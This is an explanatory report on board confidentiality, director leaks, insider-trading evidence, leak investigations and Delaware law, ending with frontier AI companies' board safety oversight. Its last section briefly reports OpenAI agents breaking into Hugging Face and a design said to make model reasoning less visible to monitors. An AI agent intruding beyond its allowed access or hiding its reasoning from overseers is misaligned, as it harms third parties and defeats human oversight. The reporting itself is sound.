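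Lucian Bebchuk and Alon Brav, who have both published research on activist funds, raised a different objection, that companies that have just settled with an activist are often going through major changes, while the comparison companies were not. Coffee and colleagues responded with two further tests. The first compared the settling companies with others where an activist had announced a stake but had not reached a settlement, and found an 11-point gap in leakage. The second looked only at the settling companies and found that leakage was about 5 points higher after the directors joined than between the activist's announcement and the directors' arrival. These tests make it more likely that the directors contributed to the leakage, but the changes the activist wanted may have begun at the same time as the directors joined.

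The news may also come from the activist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) explains that activists might tell other investors about their campaign plans before announcing them because those investors can buy shares cheaply and later vote with the activist. If a company then announces a sale that the activist had demanded, the activist's allies may have expected it without a leak from the board.

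The best evidence of inside knowledge comes from options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price before a certain date. After the new directors joined, trading increased in options that would still be open when the next Form 8-K came out. Someone who buys a thirty-day option needs to know roughly when the news will arrive, and could not learn that from a vague remark that the campaign is going well.

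The researchers also found a wider gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell the shares, which suggests that dealers feared trading against better-informed people. Such market signals are often unreliable. Ahern's *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* tested many of them against known illegal trades, and only two reliably predicted the trades when the inside information was short-lived. One of the two was a measure of this gap.

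Even if information did leak, it would still be unclear who leaked it and how, a question Becht (2019) raised on a conference slide in *Discussion of Activist Directors and Agency Costs*. A director may have briefed colleagues at the fund, as some of the agreements allowed, and one of those colleagues may have told a trader. The source could also have been a manager or lawyer at the company. Coffee and colleagues reach no conclusion about who traded or whether the trading was legal.

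*What Happens When an Activist Goes on the Board?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) attributes the increase in leakage to directors who worked for the activist. It describes as possibly the study's most surprising finding that not all activist directors were associated with more informed trading. The study's figures give this distinction little support. In the primary model, leakage rose by 7.6 points when an employee of the activist joined the board and by 7.3 points when only outsiders did. In the alternative model, the increase was larger for outsiders. The estimates for outsiders are less certain, partly because fewer agreements appointed only outsiders, but that does not mean the effect is smaller.

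Their evidence on confidentiality terms is also mixed. Only 92 of the 475 agreements expressly restricted information sharing, and about two thirds had no publicly disclosed terms on it. In the primary model, leakage rose by 11 points without a restriction and by 6 points with one, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers used companies without a settlement for comparison, leakage rose more with a restriction than without one. They do not claim that the restrictions prevented leaks, and they suggest that more discreet activists may be more willing to sign them.

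### Who tips off illegal traders

Unlike share prices, prosecutions identify individuals. Ahern (2017), in *Information networks*, collected the insider-trading cases that the SEC and the US Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013. He reconstructed 183 networks containing 622 people, who passed on 1,139 tips and made $928 million in illegal profits. One network of 50 people centred on Raj Rajaratnam, and Rajat Gupta was one of its several original sources. Another 59 networks each consisted of a single insider who traded without telling anyone.

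Ahern does not report what share of the tips began with directors. He counted 24 board members, about 4 per cent of the 622 people, but some of them may have received tips rather than given them. He also grouped directors with senior officers as "top executives", who made up 34 per cent of the people who started a chain of tips. If directors made up the same share of those top executives as of all the top executives in his data, they would be about 8 per cent of the people who started a chain. This is a rough guess, because the article does not show that the two shares were the same.

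Directors could account for a low percentage of leaks and still be more likely than anyone else to leak, because fewer of them may know the secret. A merger, for example, may be known to ten directors and a hundred bankers, lawyers and managers. To compare the groups fairly, Ahern would have needed to know how many people in each one held the secret and kept it.

In his data, directors and senior officers are only part of the problem. Bankers, lawyers, accountants and similar professionals made up 26 per cent of the first tippers, lower-level employees 16 per cent and middle managers 14 per cent. Many of these people could learn about a merger or a bad quarter without seeing a board pack.

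The original source usually gave the first tip to a friend (42 per cent of first tips) or a relative (25 per cent). A questionnaire that asks a director only about business interests would therefore miss many of the people most likely to hear a secret. Nearly half of the original sources shared the information on the day they received it.

Regulators' cases are not a random sample of insider trading. Ahern thinks his data overrepresent people who traded repeatedly and in large amounts, because regulators are more likely to notice them. Even so, Perino's *Real Insider Trading* (2020), which studied 465 defendants, found that the SEC's cases are mostly small. They typically involve mid-level employees and their friends and family, and the median direct profit in civil cases was less than $50,000. Perino also reports that, according to an internal SEC analysis, the agency's surveillance was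 good enough to catch such opportunistic trading but sometimes missed coordinated trading by sophisticated professionals. A director who tipped a careful fund manager could therefore be among the hardest to catch.

More than 93 per cent of the cases in Perino's data concerned mergers, financial results or trials of drugs and other medical products, so we can learn very little from them about leaks to reporters or competitors.

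The most alarming estimate, which Ahern cites from a 2014 working paper by Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, is that illegal insider trading precedes 25 per cent of merger announcements. Their paper concerns options trading, and unusual trading before a merger can also come from rumours or good guesses. Even if the estimate is right, it covers leaks from both companies and all their advisers, so the share that began in a boardroom could be much smaller.

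### How the number of people changes the risk

No study provides a probability that a given director will leak in a given year, but a simple calculation shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose that each person has a probability *p* of leaking in any one year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*. For *n* people to keep it for *T* years, this has to happen *nT* times in a row, so the chance of at least one leak is:

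1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over three years, the chance of at least one leak is about 26 per cent with ten people (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 45 per cent with twenty. The number of people should include everyone who sees the papers, so a board of ten directors could easily reach twenty once you count the secretary, observers, lawyers, assistants and executives who attend.

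The result depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent instead, the chance of a leak among twenty people over three years falls to about 6 per cent. With so little evidence about *p*, the formula cannot predict how often a real board will leak.

It also assumes that everyone is equally trustworthy, which isn't true of any board. Suppose nine people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, while the tenth has fallen out with the chief executive and has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of a leak within three years is then about 67 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tenth person, so removing five of the others would hardly reduce it.

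The assumption that directors leak independently fails when a board is in conflict. A dispute over the chief executive gives several directors a reason to talk at the same time. When one side leaks, the other is tempted to respond, so leaks tend to cluster. An average figure may therefore overstate the risk for a harmonious board and greatly understate it for a divided one, whatever its size.

### The cases side by side

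The table compares the documented and alleged leaks from the earlier cases. The last column includes any penalty the government imposed on the source, because the cost to the company is mostly unknown.

| Case | Motive | Recipient | How the source was found | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | To help the company, as HP later accepted | Reporters | Phone records obtained by deception | $14.5 million settlement; loss of the chairman and general counsel |
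| Deutsche Telekom | Unknown | A business magazine | Never established | Prison for a security manager; compensation for victims; about €1.7 million to charities |
| Goldman Sachs | Friendship and business ties | A hedge fund manager | Call times, trades and a wiretap | Prison and about $25 million in payments for Gupta |
| Innate Immunotherapeutics | To spare his son a loss | His son | Call times and trades | Prison and a $200,000 fine for Collins, later pardoned |
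| Church & Dwight | Friendship | A candidate for chief executive | Inquiry by a board committee | A halted search for a chief executive; $175,000 penalty for Craigie |
| Shocking Technologies | To gain a second board seat | A prospective investor | Evidence in court | The company's own legal fees |
| Illumina | To inform his employer | Icahn's funds | The information appeared in their lawsuit | A court dispute over the lawsuit's contents |
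| J.C. Penney | To change the search for a chief executive | A news outlet | He signed the letters | No search needed; Ackman resigned |
| OpenAI, alleged leaks by Zilis | Loyalty to Musk, according to OpenAI | Musk | Texts and testimony, but no court finding | Part of the wider lawsuit |
| OpenAI, memo about Altman | Unknown | *The Wall Street Journal* | Not publicly identified | None known |

The known motives in these cases mostly involved friendship, family, an employer or a dispute over how to run the company. None of the cases depended on someone paying a director cash for a secret. This fits Ahern's finding that insiders usually tip people they know well. The boards would have learned little about these directors from a background check for debts or a criminal record, but they could often have found the connections. Gupta's business ties with Rajaratnam, Teno's job with Icahn and Zilis's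 work for Musk all existed before the events in question.

The leaks at Shocking and J.C. Penney followed boardroom disputes, and Hewlett-Packard's board was already divided. Michael and Ackman were trying to change what their boards did. Gupta and Collins, who had no such quarrel, passed on news that was valuable for a few days. Settling arguments well might help a board prevent leaks like Michael's and Ackman's, but it would not have prevented Collins's phone call to his son.

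The Illumina leak and Gupta's tips were easy to trace because the recipients acted on the information where others could see it. Anonymous leaks to reporters left no such trail. No director in these cases was prosecuted for talking to the press.

The table contains no proven case of a director giving technical secrets to a competitor, which is probably the leak a frontier AI company would fear most. Such leaks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed.

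## Confidentiality policies and what a board can do after a leak

According to Hewlett-Packard, George Keyworth was trying to help the company when he spoke to CNET. Andrew Teno claimed he had told people at an Illumina board dinner that he was keeping Carl Icahn informed. A written confidentiality policy can remove such excuses by stating what is secret and whom a director may tell. The policy is less useful after a leak, because a board has little power over its own members.

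### What each clause adds

Most published advice on confidentiality policies comes from law firms that advise boards, so it tends to favour secrecy. *Maintaining Board Confidentiality* (Nathan, Amdur and Bumby, 2010) criticises how many companies define confidential information. Some policies cover only company secrets and leave out board deliberations. Others borrow a New York Stock Exchange definition, which covers information that "might be of use to competitors" or would harm the company if disclosed. A director who described a boardroom quarrel to a reporter could argue that the disclosure did no harm.

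They recommend the Walt Disney Company's policy, which covers all non-public information that directors obtain through their position, expressly including "discussions and deliberations relating to business issues and decisions". This goes further than directors' general duty of confidentiality, because Delaware judges have decided case by case what is confidential, partly by asking whether the information was material. Disney also forbids directors to use the information for their own benefit or an outsider's. That would cover a director who acts on a secret at another company without telling anyone there.

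A policy should also protect papers that nobody has labelled. NIRSA (2017), an American association for campus recreation, tries to identify confidential information when sharing it, but its policy applies even if it forgets. The AMC Institute, a trade association, asks directors to protect its secrets as they would their own, which sets a low standard for directors who are careless with their own email.

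Under a spokesperson clause, normally only the chairman, the chief executive or someone they choose may speak to the press for the company. A director's general duty of confidentiality forbids giving secrets to a reporter, but it doesn't clearly forbid talking to one. With a spokesperson clause, a director can't defend an unauthorised interview by saying he meant well. But a clause that banned all public criticism of the company would protect its reputation more than its secrets.

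A company's confidentiality policy can forbid a nominee director to share anything with their sponsor, or allow sharing if the sponsor signs its own confidentiality agreement. Kirkland & Ellis describe a compromise in which the director may pass on business and financial information but not board deliberations. The policy's clause on sharing matters most for investors whom Delaware law will probably allow to see what their director sees, including those with a contractual seat. Torys' *Conditions for information sharing between directors and nominating shareholders* (2024) describes this group as narrow.

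Clauses on email and personal devices tell directors which accounts to use, something the general duty does not specify. *Board Confidentiality and Communications* (Wisinski, 2021) describes a case about the office company WeWork in which officers of the investor SoftBank had written to SoftBank's lawyers from their email accounts at another company, Sprint. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered SoftBank to produce the emails, largely because Sprint's code of conduct warned staff to expect no privacy. An independent director who uses an account at his main employer runs a similar risk. A personal account keeps messages off that employer's system, but in a 2019 case about Papa John's, the pizza company, the same court held that directors who do company business on personal accounts should expect to have to hand over the messages.

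NIRSA's directors must return confidential papers when they leave, or earlier if asked. Another association's policy, CSCS's *Confidentiality of Board Deliberations and Board Authorized Spokespersons*, states that the papers remain the association's property and requires directors to dispose of them securely. With such a clause, a company can demand its papers back without first proving a leak, but it can't recover photographs or memories. Directors must not destroy papers that a court may need.

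Disney's ban on disclosure applies "either during or after" a director's service. Covering former directors matters because most of a director's duties end when he leaves, and he may soon join a competitor. A signed agreement would be easier to enforce against him than a policy the board adopted on its own, but Wisinski notes that few companies ask directors to sign one. Katz and McIntosh suggest giving candidates the policy before the board nominates them and asking whether they can accept it.

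Courts have treated these policies mainly as evidence of what a company regarded as secret. In 2005, a judge gave Disney's policy significant weight in refusing a former director's request for documents, according to Akin Gump's *Address Boardroom Confidentiality*. The policy covered former directors too. In the Illumina case, the court relied partly on Teno's written promise to follow the company's code. But in *Holdgreiwe*, Chancellor Allen refused to make a director sign a confidentiality agreement before inspecting records because it would "add little" to the duty the director already owed, as the National Law Review reports. A policy is therefore most useful where the general duty is vague, especially on deliberations and sponsors.

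### Controls on papers

A company can also make its papers harder to copy and limit who sees them.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Board portal, a secure website for papers | Lost folders, misdirected emails and copies on personal devices | Someone photographing the screen or describing what it shows |
| Individually marked copies | Careless forwarding, and leaks by directors who fear that the company could trace the document | Paraphrase, or a leak of what people said in the meeting |
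| Reading room, where directors read papers under supervision and leave them behind | Copying, and theft from a director's home or email | A director remembering the main facts |
| Smaller committee | Leaks by directors who never receive the details | Leaks by its members, or by the staff who brief them |
| Recusal of a conflicted director | That director learning about the subject, if he also receives no papers on it | Leaks about other subjects, or by colleagues who tell him later |

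Some of these controls, such as marked copies, can prove little. Suppose a company secretary prepares a paper for ten directors and finds four places where either of two words would do, such as "about" or "roughly". The choices produce 2⁴ = 16 versions, enough to give each director a different one. If a newspaper prints the whole paper, the company can tell whose copy it was. If the newspaper prints only a sentence containing one of the four choices, the company can rule out only the directors whose copies have the other word, perhaps half of them. If the newspaper paraphrases, the marks don't help. Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the director leaked the paper, since an assistant, a relative or a hacker could have taken the copy.

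The versions given to different directors must not differ in substance, because Delaware directors are generally entitled to the same information. A reading room may leave directors less well prepared for the meeting if they live far away or need an evening to think about a technical report.

Companies often have a director with a conflict of interest abstain from the vote but forget to restrict that director's access to the information. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman abstained on the Helion proposal, which kept their financial interests out of the decision. If a director's conflict is a tie to a competitor, however, abstaining does not keep secrets from that director, who would also have to leave the room and receive no papers on the subject. It is best to agree on this before a conflict arises, because a Delaware board cannot secretly exclude a director.

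### How to investigate lawfully

Congress did not create the approved procedure for investigating leaks that Patricia Dunn had asked for. A board can still write its own by following ordinary legal practice and avoiding the mistakes that HP and Deutsche Telekom made.

After a leak, the board should first assess the harm by establishing what got out, whether more is likely to follow, and whether investors, customers or regulators need to know. Stokdyk, Trotter and Zaheer, in *Maintaining Director Confidentiality*, recommend preparing a crisis plan so that staff know whom to call. The secretary should list everyone who had the information, including executives, lawyers and bankers, before anyone assumes that a director was responsible. Stokdyk and colleagues advise acting promptly on every leak, however insignificant. A reminder to the whole board may be enough for a harmless remark, and a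 full investigation could cause more trouble than the leak. Katz and McIntosh say a board should first make sure that its response will not create more bad publicity.

If an investigation is necessary, the board has to decide who will run it, even though its own members are suspects. It should vote on this formally, which HP's board never did. An outside law firm that does not normally work for the company's executives is the safest choice. Two directors from different sides of any boardroom dispute could supervise the investigation, so that neither can steer it alone. The written instructions should forbid deception, covert surveillance and any attempt to obtain journalists' records. They should also specify where investigators can take an objection that their superiors ignore.

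The lawyers then interview each director privately and ask everyone the same direct questions. They should explain that they represent the company, not the director. A director who spoke carelessly may admit it, especially if the board has not yet accused anyone. A denial, like Keyworth's at HP in 2005, proves little, but the interviews cost far less than a secret search.

The investigators should consider searching devices only after the interviews. A company can usually search its own email system, but its lawyers need to check local law first, because Deutsche Telekom's security manager went to prison for searching records that the company held. To search a director's own phone, the investigators should ask for written consent that limits the search to certain dates and contacts. An independent technician can do the search and hand over only what falls within those limits. The investigators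 shouldn't treat a refusal as a confession, because the director may have medical messages or another company's secrets on the same phone.

Finally, the investigators report to the board. Their report should separate what they know from what they infer and state how confident they are. The board should keep it short, because shareholders may later be able to inspect it. A suspected director should see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the board votes. The board may have to accept that it cannot identify the source.

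### What the board can do to a director

The mildest formal sanction is censure, a resolution that criticises the director but leaves them with their seat and vote. A public censure draws more attention to the leak.

The board can also move sensitive work to a committee that excludes the director. Katz and McIntosh describe this as the usual step when a director refuses to resign. The board cannot withhold all information from him, because he still needs enough to do his job, and Section 220 gives every director the right to inspect company records for a purpose related to the role. To refuse, the company must prove that his purpose is improper.

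Boards usually ask for a resignation after a serious breach, but they cannot force one. Under Section 141 of Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), directors hold office until they resign, shareholders remove them, or shareholders elect their successors. Removal normally requires the votes of a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Shareholders choose directors to act for them, and a board that could expel its own members could remove anyone who criticised the chief executive.

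Delaware judges have blocked attempts to get round this rule. In *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a by-law that would have shrunk the board, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Companies also can't use by-laws to protect directors from removal by shareholders. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) reports that a judge rejected a Nutrisystem by-law requiring more than a simple majority. But when directors serve staggered terms, so that only some of them face election each year, shareholders generally need a good reason to remove one early. A nonprofit's charter can also set different rules for its board. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Brockman as a director in 2023 without a shareholder vote.

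A judge can remove a director under Section 225 of the Delaware Code, but only after a felony conviction connected with his duties or a court judgment that he breached his duty of loyalty. The company, or a shareholder acting for it, must then bring a second case, in which the judge has to find that the director did not act in good faith and that removing him is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. The two cases could take years, and the director's term might end before they finish.

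Some companies have directors sign resignation letters in advance that take effect if they break the confidentiality policy. Wisinski warns that a director may be able to withdraw such a letter. The statute expressly allows an irrevocable resignation only when it depends on the director failing to win enough votes for re-election. A by-law could instead make anyone who breaks the policy ineligible to serve, although its validity is uncertain. Investors may also object. Katz and McIntosh quote a 2014 warning from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, that it might oppose directors who adopted restrictive eligibility rules without shareholders' approval.

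Boards often wait until the director's term ends and then decline to renominate him. This usually takes up to a year, or up to three if terms are staggered. He can keep reading board papers in the meantime, and a sponsor with a contractual right to a board seat may be able to reappoint him.

A lawsuit is the most severe option and among the least common. Wisinski reports that General Motors accused a former director in 2020 of leaking confidential information to a rival carmaker, and that a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2021. A company that wins in court may still be left with the damage. Nathan and colleagues describe *Blommer Chocolate v. Blommer* (1992), in which directors gave a competitor confidential information immediately before selling it half of the company's shares. The court refused to cancel the sale, and the competitor received seats on the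 board. The remaining directors had to discuss company policy with the competitor's representatives.

### What a company cannot keep secret

No policy can stop a director from reporting a possible securities offence to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the agency's staff about a possible offence, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It exempts some agreements about information related to legal representation. The rule's next paragraph specifically mentions directors, according to the text on FindLaw. A federal court in New York has rejected an argument that the SEC lacked authority to apply the rule to every "person", according to the National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17*.

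This creates a problem for a clause that Katz and McIntosh recommend, which requires directors to warn the company before making a legally required disclosure. In 2024 the SEC acted against GQG, an investment firm. Some of its agreements required people to tell the company about requests from the SEC (Cohen & Buckmann, *The SEC Is Serious About the Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2024). Those agreements covered employees and job candidates, but a similar clause in a board policy would be risky. The policy should state plainly that directors may speak to regulators without notice or permission.

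The SEC still enforces its whistleblower protection rule. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed, according to *Another Reminder About the Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes it as the first such case under the agency's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The rule does not protect a director who goes to a newspaper. It also covers only possible breaches of securities law, so a report about a dangerous product may need protection from a different law.

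Under Section 220 as amended in March 2025, a shareholder with a proper purpose can also inspect board and committee minutes and the materials that directors received in connection with a decision. A paper that the board discussed without taking action may fall outside that wording. To get emails, which the section does not list, a shareholder normally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. The company can black out unrelated passages and set reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses the rest. The older, looser rules still apply to requests made on or before 17 February 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Books and Records Inspection Under the Amended §220* (2025).

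A leak can help shareholders get the company's official papers. Shareholders who want those papers to investigate wrongdoing need only show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes a ruling about Paramount Global in which Vice Chancellor Laster accepted news articles based on anonymous sources as evidence. He wrote that such articles will generally be reliable enough if they come from reputable publications. A director who leaks to a reputable newspaper may therefore expose many more documents than he intended.

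The 2025 amendment does not limit what a court can order during a lawsuit. Judges can restrict who sees sensitive documents, but a confidentiality policy does not excuse a company or a director from producing them. Holmes and colleagues advise companies to keep detailed minutes and attach the main board papers, partly so that shareholders have less reason to demand emails. This is sensible for litigation, but it also makes the minutes more valuable to anyone who steals them.

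### Can a leak be justified?

During the HP scandal, Justin Fox wrote in *Time* that shareholders sometimes want directors to be "blabbermouths". Nell Minow, a specialist in corporate governance, complained about journalists' "automatic bias in favor of leaks". Katz and McIntosh cite both articles but firmly favor secrecy. Moscow, in *Director Confidentiality*, is more moderate. He finds limited legal authority for a blanket ban on disclosures and points out that many do the company no damage.

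The argument for some leaks is that executives control most of what outsiders learn. Boeing's directors learned something important from *The Wall Street Journal*'s article about MCAS that management had not told them, and people's lives depended on it. Nothing suggests that a director was the newspaper's source.

The opposing argument is that leaks destroy candour. The judge in the Disney case worried about what would happen if any shareholder could publish directors' preliminary opinions. Even William Ackman, who gave some of his letters to the press, wrote in one of them that "extreme candor among directors is critical". The argument is persuasive for remarks made in confidence, since few people would criticise a chief executive freely if they expected to read their words in a newspaper. But American boards continue to function even though directors know that a court may read their emails.

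Protecting candour among directors is a weaker reason for keeping facts about a product secret than for keeping board discussions secret, because a director can reveal that a device is dangerous without repeating what any colleague said about it. If he also describes the board's argument, he damages trust without making anyone safer.

Directors also have less excuse for leaking than employees do, because they can demand records, question managers, hire lawyers and raise the matter with the whole board. If that fails, they can go to a regulator, or resign and explain why. These routes may be too slow in an emergency, and a regulator may ignore the warning. A director who has tried them and still knows of a serious danger has a much better case for leaking than one who has merely lost a vote but, given the Delaware decisions, can't count on a judge to agree.

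## Whether frontier AI boards can receive detailed safety information in confidence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed that a committee of its independent directors would receive reports on whether its most capable models are under control. The reports would give those directors information that competitors and hackers would want.

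### The Accord's board committee

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A board committee oversees the whole system. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee will "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors, and will ensure the company fixes any problems.

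Directors who received reports directly from auditors would depend less on managers than Boeing's directors did. But the Accord is voluntary and one page long. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The Accord's clause on boards also does not specify how detailed the reports must be or which outside ties would stop a director from counting as independent.

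On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. None of the six companies appears to have publicly named a committee for this purpose by the time of the December meeting with officials.

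OpenAI and Anthropic each had a board safety committee that could receive detailed safety information in confidence. Nvidia created a committee on 17 November, but it oversees national security policy, export controls and trade risks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026). Nvidia was then in a crisis over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had signed the Accord. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

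Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had apparently announced nothing comparable. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, already have audit committees of independent directors, which could take on the work. These committees would need technical help, because their members usually know more about accounting than about software that can break into computers.

### Legal rules on reporting to the board

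California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of this reporting a legal basis. An AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its approach to catastrophic risks, including how its internal governance ensures that staff follow it. The law does not require a board safety committee.

Its section on whistleblowers is more useful to directors. The developer must provide an anonymous channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. Developers may black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, but this exception does not allow managers to withhold employees' reports from the board.

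The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee the most serious risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit should report to that body on whether the company's precautions are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

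These rules call for companies to inform some directors about safety, but none specifies what technical detail a director should see, so for now each company largely decides for itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

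The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. Under the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the committee has the final say on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

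Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under the restructuring terms, he sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may observe the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a firm that tests the security of AI models, including those of other developers. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board at the time of the restructuring, runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Adam D'Angelo, another director at the time, ran Quora and its chatbot app.

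In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While at OpenAI he had helped develop one of the main methods for training chatbots, and he left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models could threaten the people who make them. On joining the board, he wrote publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. Given that view, he probably won't accept a vague summary of safety information.

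Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and served until 2024. Nothing suggests that he has misused information from either company.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees, elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in it and are paid only for their service. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public. According to its registration document, the *S-1*, the trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the board.

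The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists seven board seats as of 7 October:

| Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |

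The vacancy matters because, with six directors, the trust's three appointees cannot outvote the others, and the chief executive can break a tie.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Neither has made a career in AI research, so they are less likely than Kolter or Christiano to have friends at competing laboratories, but they will find it harder to tell whether something is missing from a technical report.

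The trustees advise the company on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy required its leaders to share the assessment behind certain deployment decisions with the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Each trustee who sees such an assessment is another person who could leak it. Trustees are not directors of Anthropic, and their confidentiality obligations depend largely on an agreement that, according to loops, was not public in early October.

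Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital. Venture capital firms like Spark invest in many technology companies, so Anthropic needs to know which of those companies compete with it. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Google develops rival models, but neither has a seat on Anthropic's board. In the S-1, Anthropic describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". This is safer than OpenAI's former arrangement with Microsoft, which sent an observer to OpenAI's board meetings.

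### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. It applies when each has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold of roughly $50 million, which the government adjusts every year. Nobody has to prove that the person passed on a secret. The law is meant to stop competitors from coordinating, but it also prevents one person from reading both companies' board papers.

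However, it allows two competitors to share a director if either one's competing sales are less than 2 per cent of its total sales. Suppose a cloud computing company has sales of $200 billion a year, including $3 billion from a chatbot that competes with a smaller company's. That is 1.5 per cent, so the same person may sit on both boards. A laboratory that has spent billions on a model but not yet sold anything has no competing sales, although its plans may be what a competitor most wants to see.

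The ban also does not cover most of the ties in the earlier cases. It does not apply to close personal relationships, such as Shivon Zilis's with Elon Musk. Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, although US competition authorities argued in January 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it covers board observers too. A director may leave one company and join its rival the next day. If two companies start to compete after someone has joined both boards, that person normally has a year to give up one of the posts.

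A company therefore has to ask its directors about their investments, relatives, close friends and previous jobs. It should ask again whenever a director's circumstances change, as Zilis's did while she was on OpenAI's board.

The Accord may create another way for confidential information to pass between competitors, because the signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that this could raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A director who attended such meetings would need clear instructions about what not to discuss.

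### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees know far more about a company's models than its directors do. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak about the internal design of its models. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. The fullest account is from *The Wall Street Journal*, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

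The investigation followed a 1 September article in *The Information*, a technology news site. The article claimed that a new technique made the Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused".

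OpenAI allegedly suspected the researchers of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in *The Information*.

At least two of the researchers said they had official reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni had written a proposal that companies avoid designs that stop people from reading a model's reasoning. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, a nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, that July. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak said he was told his dismissal was about how he communicated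 with METR, but he said "talking to METR" was his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

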